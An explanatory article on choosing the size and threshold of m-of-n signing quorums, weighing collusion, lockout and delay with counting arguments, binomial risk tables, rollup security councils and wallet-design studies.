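# Choosing the size and threshold of a quorum: collusion, lockout and speed

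## What does an m-of-n rule promise, and how can it fail?

An m-of-n rule lets any m people out of a group of n approve an action. Each person, called a signer, holds one key and can give one approval with it. The number m is the threshold, and any set of at least m signers is a quorum. Companies follow such a rule when they ask for several signatures on a cheque. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) gives the example of a nuclear submarine that needs the word of both its captain and its first officer before a launch. Several firms sell storage under a 2-of-3 rule for Bitcoin, a digital currency that owners spend by signing with secret keys.

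Suppose three directors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, guard a company's account under that 2-of-3 rule. Any two of them can make a payment. If Ben loses his key, Ana and Chloe can still pay the staff. If a thief copies Ben's key, the thief cannot make a payment without a second signature. In general, an m-of-n rule promises that any m signers can act and that fewer than m cannot.

### Counting signatures or splitting a key

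A multisignature is the simplest way to enforce the rule. Each signer has a separate key, and a bank's computer or a blockchain checks each signature against a list of n names and acts once it has m valid signatures.

The other way is to have a single key and give each signer a share of it. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to do this with any m and n. He began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

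Shamir replaced the padlocks with a curve, which for a 2-of-3 rule is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5, and we pick a random line that has height 5 at x = 0, say y = 5 + 2x. Ana receives the point (1, 7), Ben (2, 9) and Chloe (3, 11). Any two points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the secret. Ana's point alone is consistent with every possible secret, so she learns nothing about the secret from it. Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which leaves every value of the secret equally likely. A threshold of three needs a parabola, and higher thresholds need curves of higher degree.

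With secret sharing alone, some machine must put the key together to use it, and the key is vulnerable while it is whole. Threshold signatures avoid this. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes a 3-of-3 case in which the signing key is the sum of three shares. Each signer signs with one share, and multiplying the three partial results gives an ordinary valid signature. After the first split, nobody needs to hold the whole key again.

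A multisignature can show which people signed, which helps if someone has to answer for the decision later, and it can require one signature from each of several departments. A threshold signature looks like any other signature and hides who took part. Its signers can also replace their key shares without changing the public key. A group has to choose m and n whichever method it uses.

### Capture and lockout

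Capture happens when a quorum approves an action that should not have gone through. The m signers may have colluded, someone may have deceived them, or a thief may have taken their keys. All three cases produce m valid signatures, so the rule does not stop the action.

Lockout is the opposite failure, in which too few signers can or will sign a legitimate action. Ray and Saraswathi call it a common problem among Bitcoin owners and point to the large sums that people pay to recover lost coins. Computer scientists class capture as a safety failure (something bad happens) and lockout as a liveness failure (something good never happens).

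How many signers does each failure take? Capture takes m, by definition. For lockout, suppose that b signers are missing. The n − b who remain can still approve as long as they number at least m, so approval stops only when b is larger than n − m. The smallest number that does it is n − m + 1, and any set of that many signers is a blocking group. Add the two numbers together:

m + (n − m + 1) = n + 1

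The number of signers needed to capture the group and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1. With n fixed, raising the threshold by one therefore means that capture takes one more signer and blocking takes one fewer.

| Rule | Signers for capture (m) | Blocking group (n − m + 1) | Sum (n + 1) | Faulty signers the rule tolerates, whichever way they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
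| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 6-of-8 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

The 1-of-5 rule almost never locks anyone out, but a single dishonest signer can capture it. The 3-of-3 rule is as hard to capture as 3-of-5, but losing one key locks everyone out. Brandão and colleagues likewise note that their 3-of-3 signature keeps the key secret if two shares are stolen, but a single participant who sends nothing stops every signature. They warn against assuming that a higher threshold improves every aspect of security, and the table supports this.

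The number of signers needed to capture a quorum and the number needed to block it have a fixed sum, which rises only when the group adds signers. The choice of m determines how that increase is divided. Going from 2-of-3 to 2-of-5 raises the number needed to block from two to four. Capture still takes two signers, but the attacker can now choose from ten pairs instead of three. Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 raises both numbers from two to three. Brandão and colleagues note that splitting a key into more shares enlarges the attack surface, since each share can be stolen, and that with a low threshold a split key can be easier to attack than a whole one.

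Two rules with the same ratio m/n can need different numbers of signers for capture and lockout. A 4-of-6 group can be captured by four signers and locked out by three, while a 2-of-3 group takes two for either. Ray and Saraswathi's model reduces the rule to this ratio and so treats the two schemes as the same, which they say is a simplification.

### How many faulty signers can a group survive?

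The last column of the table comes from a short argument. Let f be the number of signers who might turn out faulty, and assume that nobody knows in advance which way they will fail. They might all sign something bad. To survive that, the threshold must exceed their number:

m ≥ f + 1

They might instead all withhold their signatures. The other n − f must then be enough to reach the threshold, which means

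n − m ≥ f

Adding the two conditions gives n ≥ 2f + 1. A group needs three members to survive one faulty signer, five to survive two, and nine to survive four. When n is exactly 2f + 1, only the bare majority, m = f + 1, satisfies both conditions.

Shamir recommended this arrangement for guarding keys. *Flow* (2020), a blockchain design, reaches it by fixing the size of a committee that produces random numbers, then setting f, the number of corrupt members it tolerates, at half of n − 1, rounded down. In the current NIST document, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) call this condition, f < n/2, an "honest majority". Computers that must agree on a shared record need more members, n ≥ 3f + 1. The University of Maryland's course notes, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerence*, explain that the computers have to proceed on n − f replies, while the f silent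 machines may be honest but slow and f of the replies may be false.

An even-sized group survives no more faulty members than a group with one fewer signer. Four signers survive one faulty member, the same as three. But the fourth signer lets the group choose between extra protection from capture (3-of-4) and extra protection from lockout (2-of-4).

Assuming that each faulty signer might fail either way is often too cautious for keys alone. A key that burns in a fire counts only towards lockout, and a key that someone has copied, while the signer still has the original, counts only towards capture. Swambo, Hommel and colleagues (2020), in *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults*, therefore give a wallet separate allowances of n − m lost keys and m − 1 leaked ones. Under a 3-of-5 rule, fire could destroy two keys and spies could copy two of the other three, and the owners would still control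 the money. A key that a thief carries off counts towards both allowances, as does a signer who has turned against the group, since that person can sign what is bad and refuse what is good. The allowances describe keys better than people, because Swambo and colleagues assume that the people running the wallet are honest and leave malicious insiders as an open question.

A group can also restore its margin. After one theft, a 2-of-3 group is captured if one more key is stolen and locked out if one more is lost. If the two remaining signers replace the shares and destroy their old ones, the thief's share becomes useless and the count of stolen and lost keys returns to zero. Brandão and colleagues recommend considering such refreshes at regular intervals, since a group may never notice that someone has copied a share.

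### Why a signature goes missing

A signature can be missing for four different reasons, which need very different remedies, but the formula for the blocking group counts them all the same way.

A signer may have lost the key. Swambo and colleagues list data decay, disaster, theft and supplier faults as causes of key loss in hardware devices. The loss is permanent and often goes unnoticed, since a 3-of-5 group that has lost two keys can still sign until it loses a third. Swambo and colleagues therefore include in their protocol a routine check in which each device proves that it still holds its key.

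A signer may be unreachable because they are on a flight, ill, or unable to get their key from a vault that someone else controls and won't open that day. Waiting solves most of these problems, but if a signer dies, the key is lost unless someone else can get to it. Swambo and colleagues say their protocol cannot handle a signer's death.

Refusal is harder to classify. A signer who refuses a fraudulent payment is doing their job, but refusing a legitimate one moves the group towards lockout, and signers may disagree in good faith about which kind of payment it is. More keys and better devices don't resolve that disagreement.

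Signing can also fail when every key is safe and every signer is willing, if the mechanism that combines the approvals is broken. In an example from Brandão and colleagues, a participant in their 3-of-3 scheme returns a signature share with the right format but the wrong value, and the combined signature is useless. Brandão and Peralta accept "security with abort" for schemes in which availability is not critical, meaning that a malicious participant may be able to halt the signing but not forge a signature or learn the key. A buyer who reads that such a scheme tolerates two corrupt members out of five should ask whether the figure covers lockout. It helps a great deal if the scheme can identify who caused the halt, because the others can then retry without that person.

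Signers can collude to block an action as well as to approve one, and under a strict threshold blocking takes fewer of them. *Collusion-Resistant Worker Set Selection for Transparent and Verifiable Voting* (2022) covers the case for electronic referendums, where the workers who count the votes each hold a share of a secret. If fewer honest workers are active than the threshold requires, the dishonest ones can prevent the count by doing nothing. In a 6-of-8 group, three signers can block any payment by refusing to sign, while a fraudulent payment takes six. Those three can also sell their consent without breaking any rule of the scheme.

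Shamir saw this as a feature that a group should set on purpose. He observed that requiring unanimous consent gives every member a veto that can "paralyze the activities of the group", and that a suitable choice of m and n lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. His scheme also allows unequal power. A company can set the threshold at three and give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one. The identity then counts shares rather than people, and the president alone can sign a cheque or capture the account.

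### Approval that comes too late

Besides capture and lockout, a quorum can fail by acting too late. Brandão and colleagues point out that blocking a cryptographic operation can be catastrophic when it is part of a time-sensitive critical mission. The same holds for a group of people. If a payment is due at noon and the last approval it needs arrives at one o'clock, the group misses the deadline just as if it had never reached a quorum. Waiting time, the interval from a request until the m-th approval arrives, is therefore a third quantity to weigh when choosing m and n.

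Suppose Ana answers a request after ten minutes, Ben after two hours, and Chloe, who is asleep on another continent, after nine hours. The group waits ten minutes under a 1-of-3 rule, two hours under 2-of-3 and nine hours under 3-of-3. All three rules are fast enough for an invoice due next week. If a decision is needed within the hour, even 2-of-3 amounts to a lockout, although nobody has lost a key or refused to sign. How long a real group takes depends on how its members' delays vary, but a higher threshold never shortens the wait, and adding a signer under the same threshold never lengthens it.

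## How likely is a given quorum to be captured or locked out?

Counting signers shows how many must fail before a group is captured or locked out. To find how likely that is, we also need the chance that each signer fails.

Let q be the probability that a given signer is compromised, by collusion, deception or theft, during some period, such as a year. Let u be the probability that the signer is unavailable when the group needs a signature.

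The three directors use a 2-of-3 rule, and q = 1%. The chance that Ana and Ben are compromised and Chloe is not is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two directors are compromised is 0.000297. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.000001. The total chance of capture is therefore 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

For any m and n, the same reasoning gives two sums, in which C(n, i) = n! / (i! (n − i)!) is the number of ways to choose i signers out of n.

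Chance of capture = sum, for i from m to n, of C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i)

Chance of lockout = sum, for j from n − m + 1 to n, of C(n, j) × u^j × (1 − u)^(n − j)

These are binomial formulas, which engineers use for any machine that needs k of its n parts to work. According to Adams's *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a note written at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, the number of parts must be fixed, each must have the same chance of working, and one failure must not affect another. In one example, a rescue mission needs six of its eight helicopters, each of which is 80% reliable, so the chance of success is 79.7%. Adams points out that this figure doesn't account for a common cause, meaning one event that grounds several helicopters at once. The figures below for groups of signers don't account for common causes either.

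### Five signers, five possible thresholds

Suppose that a group has five signers, with q = 1% and u = 5%.

| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of lockout | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 4.9% | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.098% | 0.003% | 0.101% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.12% | 0.117% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00000001% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

A 3-of-5 quorum is locked out when at least three signers are missing. There are ten ways for exactly three to be missing, with a combined probability of 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128. Four missing signers add 0.000030 and five add almost nothing, so the total is 0.00116, or 0.12%.

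Each time the threshold rises by one, an attacker must compromise one more signer, which multiplies the chance of capture by roughly 1%. The exact factor depends on how many sets of signers could meet the threshold. Five people form ten pairs and ten trios, so going from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5 divides the risk by about 100. They form only five sets of four, so going to 4-of-5 divides it by about 200. Each step also shrinks the blocking group by one, which removes a factor of 5% from the lockout calculation. The chance of lockout rises 39-fold from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5, 20-fold from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5, and 10-fold from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5.

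The sum in the last column slightly overstates the chance that something goes wrong, because both failures can happen together. It also weights them equally, which makes 2-of-5 slightly better than 3-of-5. If capture is more than about 1.2 times as bad as lockout, 3-of-5 is better. It is clearly better for a company that would lose its whole balance in a theft but only a week's work in a lockout.

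Brandão and colleagues distinguish reliability, the probability of never failing, from availability, the proportion of time the system works, and note that both depend on how long the system has to run. Suppose u stands for permanent loss, and each signer in a 3-of-5 group has a 5% chance of losing their key each year. If nobody checks for ten years, each key has a 40% chance of being lost and the group has a 32% chance of lockout. If the signers check every year and replace any lost keys, the chance of lockout over the ten years is about 1.2%.

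A backup copy of each key also changes the inputs, and we can calculate the effect by using the formula twice. Adams does this for a spacecraft that needs two of its four gyroscopes, each of which needs one of its two sensors. He first works out the reliability of a gyroscope and then puts that figure into the formula for the spacecraft. If every signer in the 3-of-5 group keeps two copies of the key in separate places, the chance that a signer loses the key falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance that a thief finds at least one copy rises from 1% to 2%. Lockout drops from 0.12% to about 0.00002%, and capture rises from 0.001% to 0.008%. That is a very good exchange if u consists of lost keys, but a second copy doesn't help when a signer is ill or on a flight.

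### The same ratio with more people

The formulas also put numbers on the difference between 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, which Ray and Saraswathi treat as one rule. With q = 1% and u = 5%, the results are far apart:

| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.000015% | 0.22% |

The larger group is about 2,000 times less likely to be captured and about three times less likely to be locked out.

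This holds only if the added signers are about as dependable as the first three. If each newcomer is unavailable more than about 10% of the time, against 5% for the others, the 4-of-6 group is locked out more often than the original 2-of-3. The margin is much wider for capture, which would still be slightly less likely than before if each newcomer had a 20% chance of being compromised. For a group that wants to grow, the new signers' availability is therefore the first concern.

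If all the signers are unreliable, enlarging the group at a fixed ratio can make lockout more likely. With u at 30%, a 2-of-3 group is locked out 22% of the time and a 4-of-6 group 26%. The two are equally likely to be locked out when u is a little over 21%. In very large groups, the share of missing signers is close to u, so a two-thirds rule almost never causes lockout when u is below one-third and almost always does when u is above it.

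### Buterin's calculation for security councils

So far the signers have been the only safeguard, but many systems have another check on the action, which can change the best threshold. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worked through such a case in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025).

His subject is rollups, networks that process transactions on their own and settle the results on Ethereum. A program called a proof system checks those results. Because the program may have bugs, most rollups also have a security council, a group of signers who can overrule it. Buterin compares three arrangements, known as stages:

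- At stage 0 a simple majority of the council, 4-of-7 in his example, can overrule the proof system.
- At stage 1 the council needs 75%, or 6-of-8, and at least three members, enough to block, must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup.
- At stage 2 the council can act only on a provable bug, for instance when two proof systems contradict each other, and can only choose between their answers.

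He assumes that each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", and that a broken member signs what is wrong and fails to sign what is right. He also assumes a single proof system, so the council has no role at stage 2. Let p be the chance that the proof system fails.

A stage 0 rollup fails if at least four of the seven members are broken, whatever the proof system does, and the chance of that is 0.2728%. A stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. Six broken members can force through a false result by themselves, which has a 0.0023% chance. The proof system can also fail while at least three members are broken, so that the council cannot correct it. The chance of this is 3.81%, the chance of three or more broken members, multiplied by p, the chance that the proof system fails. A stage 2 rollup fails with probability p.

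| Chance that the proof system fails (p) | Stage 0 (4-of-7) | Stage 1 (6-of-8) | Stage 2 (no council) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27% | 0.76% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

Stage 1 is the safest choice when p is between 0.0024% (about one chance in 41,000) and 7.1%. Stages 1 and 2 are equally safe at the lower value, where p = 0.0381p + 0.0000234, and stages 0 and 1 are equally safe at the upper value, where 0.0381p + 0.0000234 = 0.002728.

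A 6-of-8 council has a 3.81% chance of lockout, fourteen times the 4-of-7 council's chance of failing. That would make 6-of-8 look like a poor rule if the council had to approve everything. At stage 1, however, a lockout matters only if the proof system has also failed, while a captured council can do harm at any time. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold high and accept more lockouts.

A larger council with the same ratio does better here too. Arbitrum, a rollup, has a council that needs 9 of its 12 members to act, according to *Security Councils in Practice* by L2BEAT, a group that monitors rollups. With Buterin's 10%, this council has a 0.00002% chance of capture and a 2.6% chance of lockout. Stage 1 would then be best for any p between about 0.00002% and 10.6%.

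The conclusion reverses when a result takes effect unless the council stops it. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes an attack on such a rollup. The attacker bribes four council members to do nothing, which is enough to block the council from acting. The attacker then submits a false result, waits seven days and takes the money. Under a 13-of-13 rule, bribing one member would be enough. The formula for lockout here gives the chance of theft. If ten of thirteen members must agree to step in, and each has a 10% chance of being broken, the chance that at least four are broken is 3.4%. Under 13-of-13, the chance that at least one is broken is 75%.

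Buterin calls his assumptions "very imperfect" because council members can collude or be hacked or coerced together by one attacker, and because a rollup can combine several proof systems. He thinks both points favour stages 1 and 2, and that stage 0 is almost never justified. The objection he hears most is that six of eight members may be too slow to sign an urgent fix. To address this, he would let any one member delay withdrawals. He also warns against hurrying to stage 2 if that takes effort away from improving the proof system.

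### When the inputs are guesses

Buterin chose 10% as an illustration, without measurements. If each member's chance of breaking were 2%, the change from stage 0 to stage 1 would come at p = 1.3% instead of 7.1%, still the same order of magnitude. The change from stage 1 to stage 2 would move from one chance in 41,000 to about one in 580 million. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), which reproduces his chart, describes its input probabilities as "perceived" and subjective.

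Other work also uses assumed probabilities. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023), which compares ways of combining keys of different quality, gives an ordinary key a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking, and a weak key a 30% chance of one or the other. Ray and Saraswathi picked the probability curves in their model so that they could solve the equations.

A group can measure u with a drill, though few publish the results. ENS's *Security Council* (2026) describes a January 2026 drill in which the council of the Ethereum Name Service asked its eight members to sign empty transactions. Four signatures, enough to meet the threshold, arrived within two hours, and all eight arrived in under two days. Up to half of the members were therefore missing after two hours and none after two days, so any figure for u needs a deadline attached. A single drill is also weak evidence, because if each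 member had a 31% chance of missing the two-day deadline, all eight would still answer in time about one time in twenty. The council of ZKsync, a rollup, has run a simulated emergency with a target of three hours.

Measuring q is harder, because compromises are rare and often go unnoticed. Suppose five signers go ten years without a known theft or fraud. The chance of such a record is 90% if q is 0.2% a year, 61% if q is 1%, and still 8% if q is 5%.

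Errors in these inputs grow quickly because the formulas raise the inputs to a power. If a 3-of-5 group estimates q at 1% and it is really 5%, the chance of capture is about 120 times what the group calculated. The next table shows which threshold gives a group of five the lowest sum of the two risks when its estimates of q and u are each right, five times too high or five times too low. The sum is in brackets.

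| | u = 1% | u = 5% | u = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2% | 3-of-5 (0.001%) | 2-of-5 (0.007%) | 1-of-5 (1.1%) |
| q = 1% | 3-of-5 (0.002%) | 2-of-5 (0.10%) | 2-of-5 (1.7%) |
| q = 5% | 4-of-5 (0.10%) | 3-of-5 (0.23%) | 2-of-5 (3.8%) |

Every threshold except 5-of-5 is the best choice for some values of q and u in the table, so a group that has only guessed at those values cannot use the formulas to find its ideal threshold. It can still look for one that does tolerably well across the table. When u is 5% or less, the capture and lockout risks of a 3-of-5 group total at most 0.24% for any q in the table, while those of a 2-of-5 group reach 2.3%. When u is 25%, a 3-of-5 group has a 10% chance of lockout, and 2-of-5 is safer.

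The choice between these two rules depends mostly on whether u is closer to 5% or 25%. A few unannounced drills, with the same deadline as the group's most urgent decisions, would usually be enough to tell.

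## What is the best threshold for a given set of keys?

If a group knows how often its signers fail, it can calculate the best threshold directly instead of comparing every possible m. Sah (1990) derived a formula for this in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, which covers relay circuits and committees that accept or reject projects.

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 makes a difference only when exactly k signers would approve. If the request is fraudulent, the higher threshold then prevents a capture. If the request is legitimate, the higher threshold causes a lockout. Let c be the cost of a capture divided by the cost of a lockout, multiplied by the number of fraudulent requests for each legitimate one. The higher threshold is worth having as long as

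c × C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k) > C(n, k) × (1 − u)^k × u^(n − k)

where q and u are again the chances that a signer is compromised or unavailable. The term C(n, k) cancels. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

K = [ln c + n × ln((1 − q) / u)] / ln[(1 − q)(1 − u) / (q × u)]

The best threshold is K, rounded up to a whole number.

For five signers with q = 1%, u = 5% and c = 1, K is 1.98, so 2-of-5 is best. The best rule is 3-of-5 when c is between about 1.2 and about 2,200, so a company doesn't have to decide whether a theft would be ten times or a thousand times as bad as a lockout.

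Each additional signer of the same quality adds 0.4 to K, so the best threshold for a large group of such signers is about 40% of its members. The bare majority that Shamir recommended is best when signers are equally likely to fail in either direction and c is 1. Sah shows that if signers are more likely to approve a fraudulent request than a legitimate one, the best rule is either to approve everything or to require every signer's approval.

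The formula assumes that all signers are alike and compares only thresholds, though a group could also adopt a rule such as "the treasurer and any one director". *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, an earlier study of relays and juries, looks for the conditions under which a k-of-n rule is the best of all possible arrangements, which don't always hold.

### Safe, lost, leaked or stolen

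In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) compared every possible rule for a small number of keys. In his model, an owner holds several keys, an attacker wants them, and each key is in one of four states.

| State of the key | Can the owner use it? | Can the attacker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No |
| Lost | No | No |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | No | Yes |

In a group of people, a signer who has changed sides is like a stolen key. The earlier figure q is the chance of a leak plus the chance of theft, and u is the chance of loss plus the chance of theft. Eyal also needs to know how often both problems affect the same key, which can't be worked out from q and u alone.

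The wallet succeeds only if the owner has enough keys to satisfy the rule and the attacker doesn't. If both do, Eyal counts it as a failure. On a blockchain, the two would bid up fees to get their own transaction processed first, and the attacker could afford to give away almost the whole balance.

Two identical keys already produce a surprise. Write safe, loss, leak and theft for the probabilities of the four states, which add up to 1. A wallet with a single key succeeds with probability

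safe

A 2-of-2 wallet succeeds if both keys are safe, or if one is safe and the other has leaked:

safe² + 2 × safe × leak

A 1-of-2 wallet succeeds if both keys are safe, or if one is safe and the other is lost:

safe² + 2 × safe × loss

The single key is better than 1-of-2 when safe > safe² + 2 × safe × loss. Dividing by safe gives 1 > safe + 2 × loss. Since 1 = safe + loss + leak + theft, this means that leak + theft > loss, or

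loss − leak < theft

By the same steps, one key is better than 2-of-2 when leak − loss < theft. The owner should therefore use only one of the two keys whenever the chances of loss and leak differ by less than the chance of theft.

Suppose that each key has a 2% chance of loss, a 2% chance of a leak and a 1% chance of theft. A single key fails 5% of the time, while a 1-of-2 wallet and a 2-of-2 wallet each fail 5.95% of the time. The second key gives a thief another target, and stealing either key is enough to get into a 1-of-2 wallet or lock the owner out of a 2-of-2 wallet. If the chance of loss is instead 4% and leaks never happen, the second key is a useful spare, and a 1-of-2 wallet fails only 2.15% of the time.

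The case against 2-of-2 depends on the assumption that a frozen wallet is as bad as an emptied one. That is reasonable for a cryptocurrency, where nobody can issue a replacement key. Eyal points out that banks insure their customers against theft and let them cancel and replace keys. A company with a bank account may well prefer 2-of-2 to a single signature, since it can recover from a lockout.

### Why a fourth key may be useless

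With three keys there are 18 possible rules, including 2-of-3, "key 1 alone", and "key 3, or keys 1 and 2 together". Eyal leaves out only the rules that always approve or never approve, and those under which having an additional key could hurt. There are 166 rules for four keys, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six.

He searched the whole list of rules for up to five keys. For each rule, his program checked every combination of key states (4⁵ = 1,024 for five keys) and added up the probabilities of those in which the wallet succeeds.

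For more keys he used an evolutionary search. The program starts with a population of random rules and repeatedly draws a few at random, keeping the best of each draw. It then alters the survivors by adding or removing keys in one of the combinations that each rule accepts. It stops after many generations without improvement. The search can miss the best rule, so its result gives only an upper limit on how often the best rule fails. For up to five keys, its results were very close to those of the full search.

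In the full search, the common choice of 2-of-3 is the best of the 18 rules over a wide range of values when the chances of loss and leak are similar. The best rule is 1-of-3 if loss is much more likely than a leak, and 3-of-3 if a leak is much more likely.

If theft never happens, the best rule for four keys over a wide range of probabilities is 2-of-4 when loss is more likely than a leak, and 3-of-4 when a leak is more likely. But with a 1% or 2% chance of theft, and chances of loss and leak that are similar and below 1%, Eyal found that an asymmetric rule is best. It accepts key 4 together with any other key, or the other three keys without key 4. Shamir's method of giving some people additional shares can enforce this rule if key 4 gets two shares, the others get one each, and the threshold is three shares.

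The next table applies Eyal's model to identical keys that each have a 1% chance of loss, a 1% chance of a leak and a 1% chance of theft. The last column is the sum of the chances of capture and lockout, as in the previous section.

| Rule | Failure rate in Eyal's model | Capture plus lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 1-of-2 or 2-of-2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.206% | 0.237% |
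| 2-of-4 or 3-of-4 | 0.235% | 0.237% |
| Key 4 and any other, or the other three | 0.206% | 0.237% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.014% | 0.016% |

The asymmetric rule beats 2-of-4 and 3-of-4, but it fails exactly as often as 2-of-3. This is true for any four identical keys, whatever their chances of loss, leak and theft. An owner with four such keys could therefore leave one unused and do just as well with a 2-of-3 rule on the other three.

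Suppose that a thief has taken two of the four keys. The owner and the thief now hold two keys each, so under any threshold either both can sign, as with 2-of-4, or neither can, as with 3-of-4. The asymmetric rule lets only the holder of key 4 sign, and that is the owner half the time. In the other half, the thief takes the money and the owner is locked out. Eyal counts this as one failure, but it is two failures in the last column of the table, so the asymmetric rule beats 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 by Eyal's count and only equals them in the last column.

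If theft is the only danger and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, the best wallet fails 1% of the time with one key, 0.03% with three and 0.001% with five. Adding one more key to any of these wallets does not lower its failure rate. This agrees with the counting argument in the first section, since four signers survive no more faulty members than three do.

Adding two keys at a time helps so much that the number of keys can matter more than their quality. Suppose every key has a 1% chance of theft and never leaks. A 2-of-3 quorum fails 0.12% of the time if each key has a 1% chance of loss, while a 3-of-7 quorum fails 0.004% of the time if each key has a 3% chance of loss. Eyal concludes that an institution might do well to spread its keys among six or more executives. The calculation applies only if the additional executives are no more likely than the first three to turn against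 the company.

### Keys of different quality

Owners can also choose what kinds of keys to hold, and a key in a safe-deposit box fails in different ways from a password in someone's memory. Eyal gives each of three keys a 10% chance of failing, varies how each one fails, and finds the best rule for each set. Some of his results are below.

| How the keys can fail | Best rule | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
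| All three: 10% loss | 1-of-3 | 0.10% |
| All three: 5% loss, 5% leak | 2-of-3 | 1.45% |
| Keys 1 and 2: 5% loss, 5% leak. Key 3: 10% loss | Key 3 alone, or keys 1 and 2 together | 1.22% |
| Keys 1 and 2: 10% loss. Key 3: 10% theft | Key 1 or key 2 (key 3 unused) | 1.00% |
| All three: 10% theft | 2-of-3 | 2.80% |

The best wallets use keys that can be lost or leaked, but not both, because the owner can choose a rule that guards against that one failure. If a key can be lost but never leaks, the owner can safely let it open the wallet alone, as in the third row. Theft is the worst fault because the attacker gains the key and the owner loses it. In the fourth row, the best rule leaves out the key that might be stolen.

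In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Marwa Mouallem and Eyal extend the method to larger sets of keys and to logins for online services. They first prove that when messages can take any length of time to arrive, procedures with several rounds of messages or random choices cannot do better than the best fixed rule about which keys a person presents. The proof does not cover systems, such as time locks, that rely on any objection from the owner arriving within a fixed period.

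They also prove that for any two different sensible rules, each one succeeds under some combination of lost, leaked and stolen keys where the other fails. Choosing between rules therefore requires estimating how likely each combination is.

A few combinations account for most of the probability, so their search program considers the most likely ones first and stops when the rest could improve the result by no more than a margin the user sets. In one case with seven keys, the 100 most likely of the 16,384 combinations cover over 95% of the probability. This let them handle up to twelve keys.

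One study examined what happens when an owner adds weak keys to good ones. Each good key has a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of a leak. One kind of weak key, such as a complicated password memorised but not written down, has a 30% chance of loss and never leaks. The best rule accepts any one of these weak keys alone, or a majority of the good ones.

Two good keys under a 2-of-2 rule fail 2% of the time. According to Mouallem and Eyal, adding two weak keys cuts this to 0.6%, but their own rule gives 0.6% with one weak key and 0.19% with two, so the benefit seems larger than they claim. With two weak keys, the owner is locked out only by forgetting both passwords (a 9% chance) and losing at least one good key (a 2% chance). The chance of both happening is 0.18%. The remaining 0.01% is the chance that both good keys leak.

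The second kind of weak key is never lost but has a 30% chance of leaking. Answers to security questions, such as the name of a first pet, are an example. Online services used to let people reset a password with these answers alone. With two questions, an attacker would find both answers 9% of the time. The best rule requires the answers plus half of the good keys, rounded up. With two questions and two good keys, the failure rate is again 0.19%.

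These results suggest that a group could require the consent of someone who is always available but easily fooled, in addition to the other signatures. It could also let someone who is completely trustworthy but often unreachable act alone.

The second suggestion is risky because it depends on the trustworthy person never being deceived or robbed. If each of the two memorised passwords had even a 1% chance of leaking, the rule that accepts either password alone would fail about 2.2% of the time, slightly more often than the two good keys alone. No group can be certain that a signer has less than a 1% chance of being deceived. Requiring an additional, weak signature is safer, because an error in the estimate cannot let that signer approve anything alone.

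### Do safer keys justify a higher threshold?

Ray and Saraswathi approach the problem from the ratio τ = m/n. Let O be the chance that the owner can meet the threshold, A the chance that an attacker can, and V the value of the account. The owner loses nothing if only the owner can sign and loses V if the owner cannot sign. If both can sign, Ray and Saraswathi assume that a coin flip decides who gets the money. The expected loss is therefore

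V × (1 − O) + (V / 2) × O × A

To find the best τ, they assume that both chances fall along simple curves as the threshold rises:

O = 1 − aτ²/2 and A = 1 − bτ²/2

A larger a means that a higher threshold shuts the owner out sooner, and a larger b means the same for the attacker. Engraving a key on fire-resistant titanium lowers a, and locking it in a safe raises b. Substituting the curves into the loss gives

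loss / V = 1/2 − (b − a)τ²/4 + abτ⁴/8

The slope with respect to τ² is −(b − a)/4 + abτ²/4, which is zero when

τ* = √((b − a) / (ab))

With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best ratio is √0.6, or about 0.77. (The paper's appendix has an additional 2 under the root, which appears to be a misprint.)

The formula gives a higher threshold when b rises and when a falls. Ray and Saraswathi conclude that an owner whose keys are safer, or easier to use, should choose a higher threshold. They admit that this may seem backwards, since someone who buys a safe might expect to be able to lower the threshold. They argue that the safe reduces the expected loss, which makes a high threshold "cheaper".

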